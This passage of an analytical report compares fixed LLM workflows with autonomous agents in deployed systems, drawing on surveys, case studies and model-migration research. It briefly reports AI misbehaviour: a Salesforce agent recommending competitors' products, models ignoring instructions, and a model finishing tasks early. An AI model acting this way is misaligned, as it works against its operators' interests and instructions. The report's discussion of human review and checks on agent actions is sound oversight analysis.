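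| Task | Test cases | Chain-of-thought | Role prompt | Event-tree system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms of the accident | 3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Ordered events | 7 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 5, 6 |
| Operator actions | 7 | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 6, 6 |

The 100% accuracy in the top row means three correct out of three. A system that was right only half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of matching it. The researchers also used results on test cases to choose which settings to compare, which somewhat inflates the scores.

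The set of answers was fairly narrow. For a broken tube in a steam generator, for example, the system answered that one tube could rupture, several could rupture, or a tube could break right through. The data for the other two tasks contained only 38 cases from 11 kinds of accident, including seven in which the reactor failed to shut down automatically. A new case may therefore have closely resembled a stored one.

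Repeated training helped because it added accepted answers to the system's store. For operator actions, the system collected roughly five to eight wrong answers per training case by the time it finished. It could not retry the test cases, so the high scores do not come only from repeated guessing. But it could consult solved examples, while chain-of-thought prompting included none and often produced the wrong kind of answer. When Xiao and colleagues tested the stores of right and wrong answers separately, the right answers generally helped more.

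The comparison is therefore mainly evidence that showing a model solved examples helps. It provides little evidence about the event tree, because no version recommended actions without first working through the tree. The role prompt is also a stronger baseline than chain-of-thought, and the full system beat the role prompt by only one or two cases on operator actions.

Plant operators need the right actions in the right order, soon enough to prevent a meltdown. Xiao and colleagues measured whether experts judged the written answers correct, but did not test whether following the advice would have controlled an accident or whether operators could use it under pressure. In their training results for operator actions, they scored only the first step because GPT-4o sometimes stopped midway.

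They say that safety-critical industries should aim for 100% accuracy, but showing anything close to that takes many more cases. A system would have to get about 300 independent cases right in a row to show with 95% confidence that its accuracy is above 99%.

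## What deployed systems use

Organisations choosing between fixed workflows and agents face pressures that benchmarks don't measure, such as audits, staff wanting to check the work, and suppliers withdrawing old models. Most of the deployed systems that researchers have examined in detail follow steps set in advance. In 2026, some companies removed such steps because models had improved, while a team at Microsoft added more and cut its costs.

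### Twenty systems in use

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 deployed systems and a survey of 306 developers, 86 of whom described a system in production or pilot use. The data come from April to November 2025.

Sixteen of the 20 systems used fixed workflows. In the survey, 68% of deployed systems could run at most ten steps before they needed a person's input, and 47% could run at most four. Only 60 of the 86 respondents answered this question. A low step limit does not necessarily mean that a workflow is fixed, though Pan and colleagues treat it as a sign of one that is. An agent that freely chooses eight actions and then waits for approval stays within the ten-step limit, while a fixed pipeline with more than 20 subtasks, like some of those in the interviews, could exceed it.

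One workflow helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. A language model decides how to carry out each task. A second model scores confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the others. Quick feedback is unavailable because a mistake may become apparent only later, through lost money or a delayed approval.

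Only one of the 20 systems was free to explore without such constraints. It adapts code to new versions of Spark, a data-processing program, in a sandbox isolated from live systems. Its changes go live only after passing automated checks, which can easily catch its mistakes.

### Developers' reasons

In interviews, developers said they used workflows to keep control and to let experts review the work. Many were also automating an existing business process, so they had a sequence of steps to start from. The developers limited the number of steps because problems were complex, the model's planning was unpredictable and long runs took time.

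Difficulty in testing probably contributed too. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the outputs. If a team can't measure how often an agent that chooses its own steps goes wrong, a fixed sequence at least gives its experts known points at which to check the outputs.

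Developers also restricted what models could do. One system that diagnoses faults in online services can only read data and write reports, and engineers decide what to change. It uses the company's tools through simplified functions that hide the details of the live system. An agent that chose its own steps could work under the same restrictions.

### What the survey cannot show

These findings show which designs organisations chose, but not whether workflows made their systems reliable. The main analysis included only systems that had reached pilot or production use. If 80% of abandoned projects also used workflows, the 16 out of 20 would not be evidence that workflows help projects succeed. Companies may also choose workflows for tasks they already understand well, and those tasks would be easier to automate with any design.

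Pan and colleagues found that high step limits were more common in the full survey, which included prototypes and research systems, than among deployed systems. They suggest this is because teams reduce autonomy as they move towards deployment. But they did not follow individual systems over time, so it may instead be that the more autonomous prototypes never get deployed.

The sample is also unusual. The researchers found participants through professional contacts and events about agents, many of them connected with the University of California, Berkeley. Most interviewed teams were in the Americas, and 15 of the 20 belonged to established organisations. The results can depend heavily on who takes part. For example, 61% of the deployed systems in the survey used a ready-made agent framework, compared with 15% of those in the interviews.

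All the evidence is self-reported, and nobody inspected the systems or measured how often they failed. The finding that reliability is the main challenge is based on about 11 of 29 respondents ranking "core technical performance" first, but that category also includes scalability, response time and computing resources. The teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, so their choices may differ now.

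### Fixed workflows with few safeguards

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool for connecting automated steps in a visual editor. In one template, a program checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes, and a model sorts each new message into a category such as urgent, inquiry or billing. A model then writes a reply using a prompt for that category, and the program saves the reply as a draft.

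The model's main task was writing text in 31% of templates, extracting information in 18%, and planning or acting as an agent in 17%. The templates support the view that people often place models inside a larger fixed process, although this is partly because n8n is designed for building workflows. People can also publish templates that nobody uses.

Relatively few of these templates included human approval, a fallback or an alert for failures, unlike the systems in the interviews. The Gmail template has a check, because a person still has to send the draft. If the program sent replies automatically, the workflow would be just as fixed but much riskier.

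### Accounts from companies that sell scripts

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform for business agents, and Agent Script, which adds fixed rules to those agents. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* argues that a model, like an intern, should start with a script and gain freedom as it proves reliable, and supports this with two anecdotes.

A Salesforce agent that quizzed the company's sales staff on new products began to fixate on minor technical details, and worked well once the company added controls. A second anecdote, about a service agent, is partly evidence against rigid rules. The agent recommended competitors' software, so Salesforce banned it from mentioning any other company's product. It could then no longer help customers connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. Salesforce replaced the ban with a general instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining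 a Salesforce employee. The company doesn't report failure rates with and without scripts for either agent.

In December 2025, Holmes and McLaughlin reported in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined* that executives had told customers Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* reported that a marketing executive cited the models' randomness and tendency to ignore instructions. Morgan reported in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that Salesforce called this account of its position an oversimplification. The executives' admission is more credible than ordinary marketing because it reflects badly on a technology the company had promoted, but Salesforce also sells the less model-dependent automation that they favored.

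Some arguments for workflows do not depend on accuracy. Bulycheva and Schmedders (2026), in *How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents*, argue that a company can predict a workflow's costs, limit the data it can access and explain its decisions to a regulator. For contract review, they suggest using models to extract clauses and draft a summary, rules to compare the clauses with the firm's policy, and a lawyer to approve the result. Their article offers illustrations but no measurements, and Bulycheva works for the software company Intapp. A bank might reasonably want these benefits even if accuracy fell somewhat. Schabert and Peters also found this trade-off with stepwise procedures.

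### Turning an agent's work into code

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a Microsoft Azure system that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. An agent investigates each new kind of incident, and a person approves any changes it proposes. If the agent succeeds, the system saves its sequence of actions as a template.

By default, the template must succeed at least ten times, follow the same sequence in at least 90% of runs, and have no safety violations before it becomes a workflow in which the model only interprets or classifies information. Ordinary code can replace the model entirely once that workflow has run successfully at least 50 times, the model's classifications have been at least 99% consistent, and a person has reviewed the code.

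Over eight months, the share of runs that used no model rose from zero to about 45%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so total spending on the agents must have fallen by roughly 40% or more. Malik notes that this was not a controlled comparison. Cheaper models could have contributed to the savings, for example.

Malik also argues that the process makes the system safer, because code is easier to check and repeats its actions exactly. But only procedures that had already succeeded many times could become code, so their later success does not show that fixing the steps made them more accurate. Code can also stop working when conditions change. One fixed workflow could no longer read a command's output after a firmware update changed its format. The system went back to the version with a model, which could handle the new format, and returned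 to code after a series of successful runs.

### Removing the fixed steps

Netic, which sells telephone agents to plumbing, heating and similar businesses, replaced its flowchart with a single language model. The flowchart had grown to 223 nodes and 646 edges, according to *We replaced our 223-node agent graph with a single open-source LLM* (Arora, 2026). One caller began by saying "It's got no electric", which sent the call down the branch for electrical work. The caller then repeatedly said that the problem was the boiler. The agent acknowledged the correction, but the flowchart had no route back, so the system booked an electrical job for days later while the customer had no heat. Dennis and colleagues saw similar failures in their orchestrated conversations.

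Netic now gives one model the whole conversation and the relevant procedures, and a program checks every irreversible action before it happens. The company reports that bookings and "containment", the share of calls completed without staff, both rose by 15 percentage points. The model and much of the supporting software changed too, so the gain may not have come from removing the flowchart. Neither measure shows whether a booking was correct. The boiler call would probably have counted as a success on both because it ended in a booking.

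*What We Learned from One Year of Building Production Agents*, a post from the team at Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services, reports a similar change. Customers using Claude Sonnet 3.7 had often built graphs in which one agent fetched alarms from a monitoring service, another read the logs and a third wrote a report. When Sonnet 4 came out a few months later, a single agent with two tools could do the whole job. In the team's own tests, graph workflows were 80.8% accurate, while an agent with programmed checks before each tool call and after each response reached 100%, though the post gives few details of these tests. Like Netic, the team gave up the fixed order of steps but kept enforced checks on what the agent does.

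In March 2026, an Anthropic engineer described how he had more gradually removed parts of a scaffold for building software over several hours. An earlier version regularly restarted the conversation from handoff notes because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as its context filled up. Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, so the engineer dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6, he also stopped splitting the work into single features to be built one at a time.

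The developer first removed many components of his workflow at once. The results got worse, and he couldn't tell which components had mattered, so he began removing them one at a time. He kept a planner, because without it the model built a less complete application, and a separate evaluator, which still helped with the hardest parts. The evidence is one developer's judgement of a small number of builds, but an operator could use the same method on its own workflow. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* recommends questioning a scaffold's assumptions frequently, since they can become outdated as models improve.

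### When the model changes

Switching to a better model can also break an existing scaffold. Developers told Pan and colleagues that their scaffolds, prompts and tests had become tied to the behaviour of particular models. One team building a software development assistant had to keep old models running alongside new ones because the new ones could break its workflows.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) show how this can happen even when average scores improve. They ran 900 test items 50 times each on three successive OpenAI models. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but the success rate reliably fell by at least 20 points on 8.3% of the prompts. With the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored superficial formatting. Such formatting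 changes matter mainly when a program reads the output.

The software company Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions in 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, report that such migrations happen about once a year. They rejected two candidate models because neither could consistently produce the XML format the product required. A third had the same problem until they added examples to the prompt. Otherwise the old prompt worked surprisingly well with new models, and none of their attempts to adapt it for one of the replacements clearly improved on it.

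Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied changes to public code on GitHub after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. Developers added a median of 6 lines for applications that only sent prompts, 63 for those with agents or tools, and 693 for those with fine-tuned models. These categories don't separate fixed workflows from agents that choose their own steps, so the study doesn't show which takes less work to maintain.

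An estimated 82% of the migrations came after the old model's shutdown date, although some of those applications may no longer have been in use. Only 4.5% of the developers' change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Some developers may have tested without saying so, but many probably did not know whether the new model did the job as the old one had.
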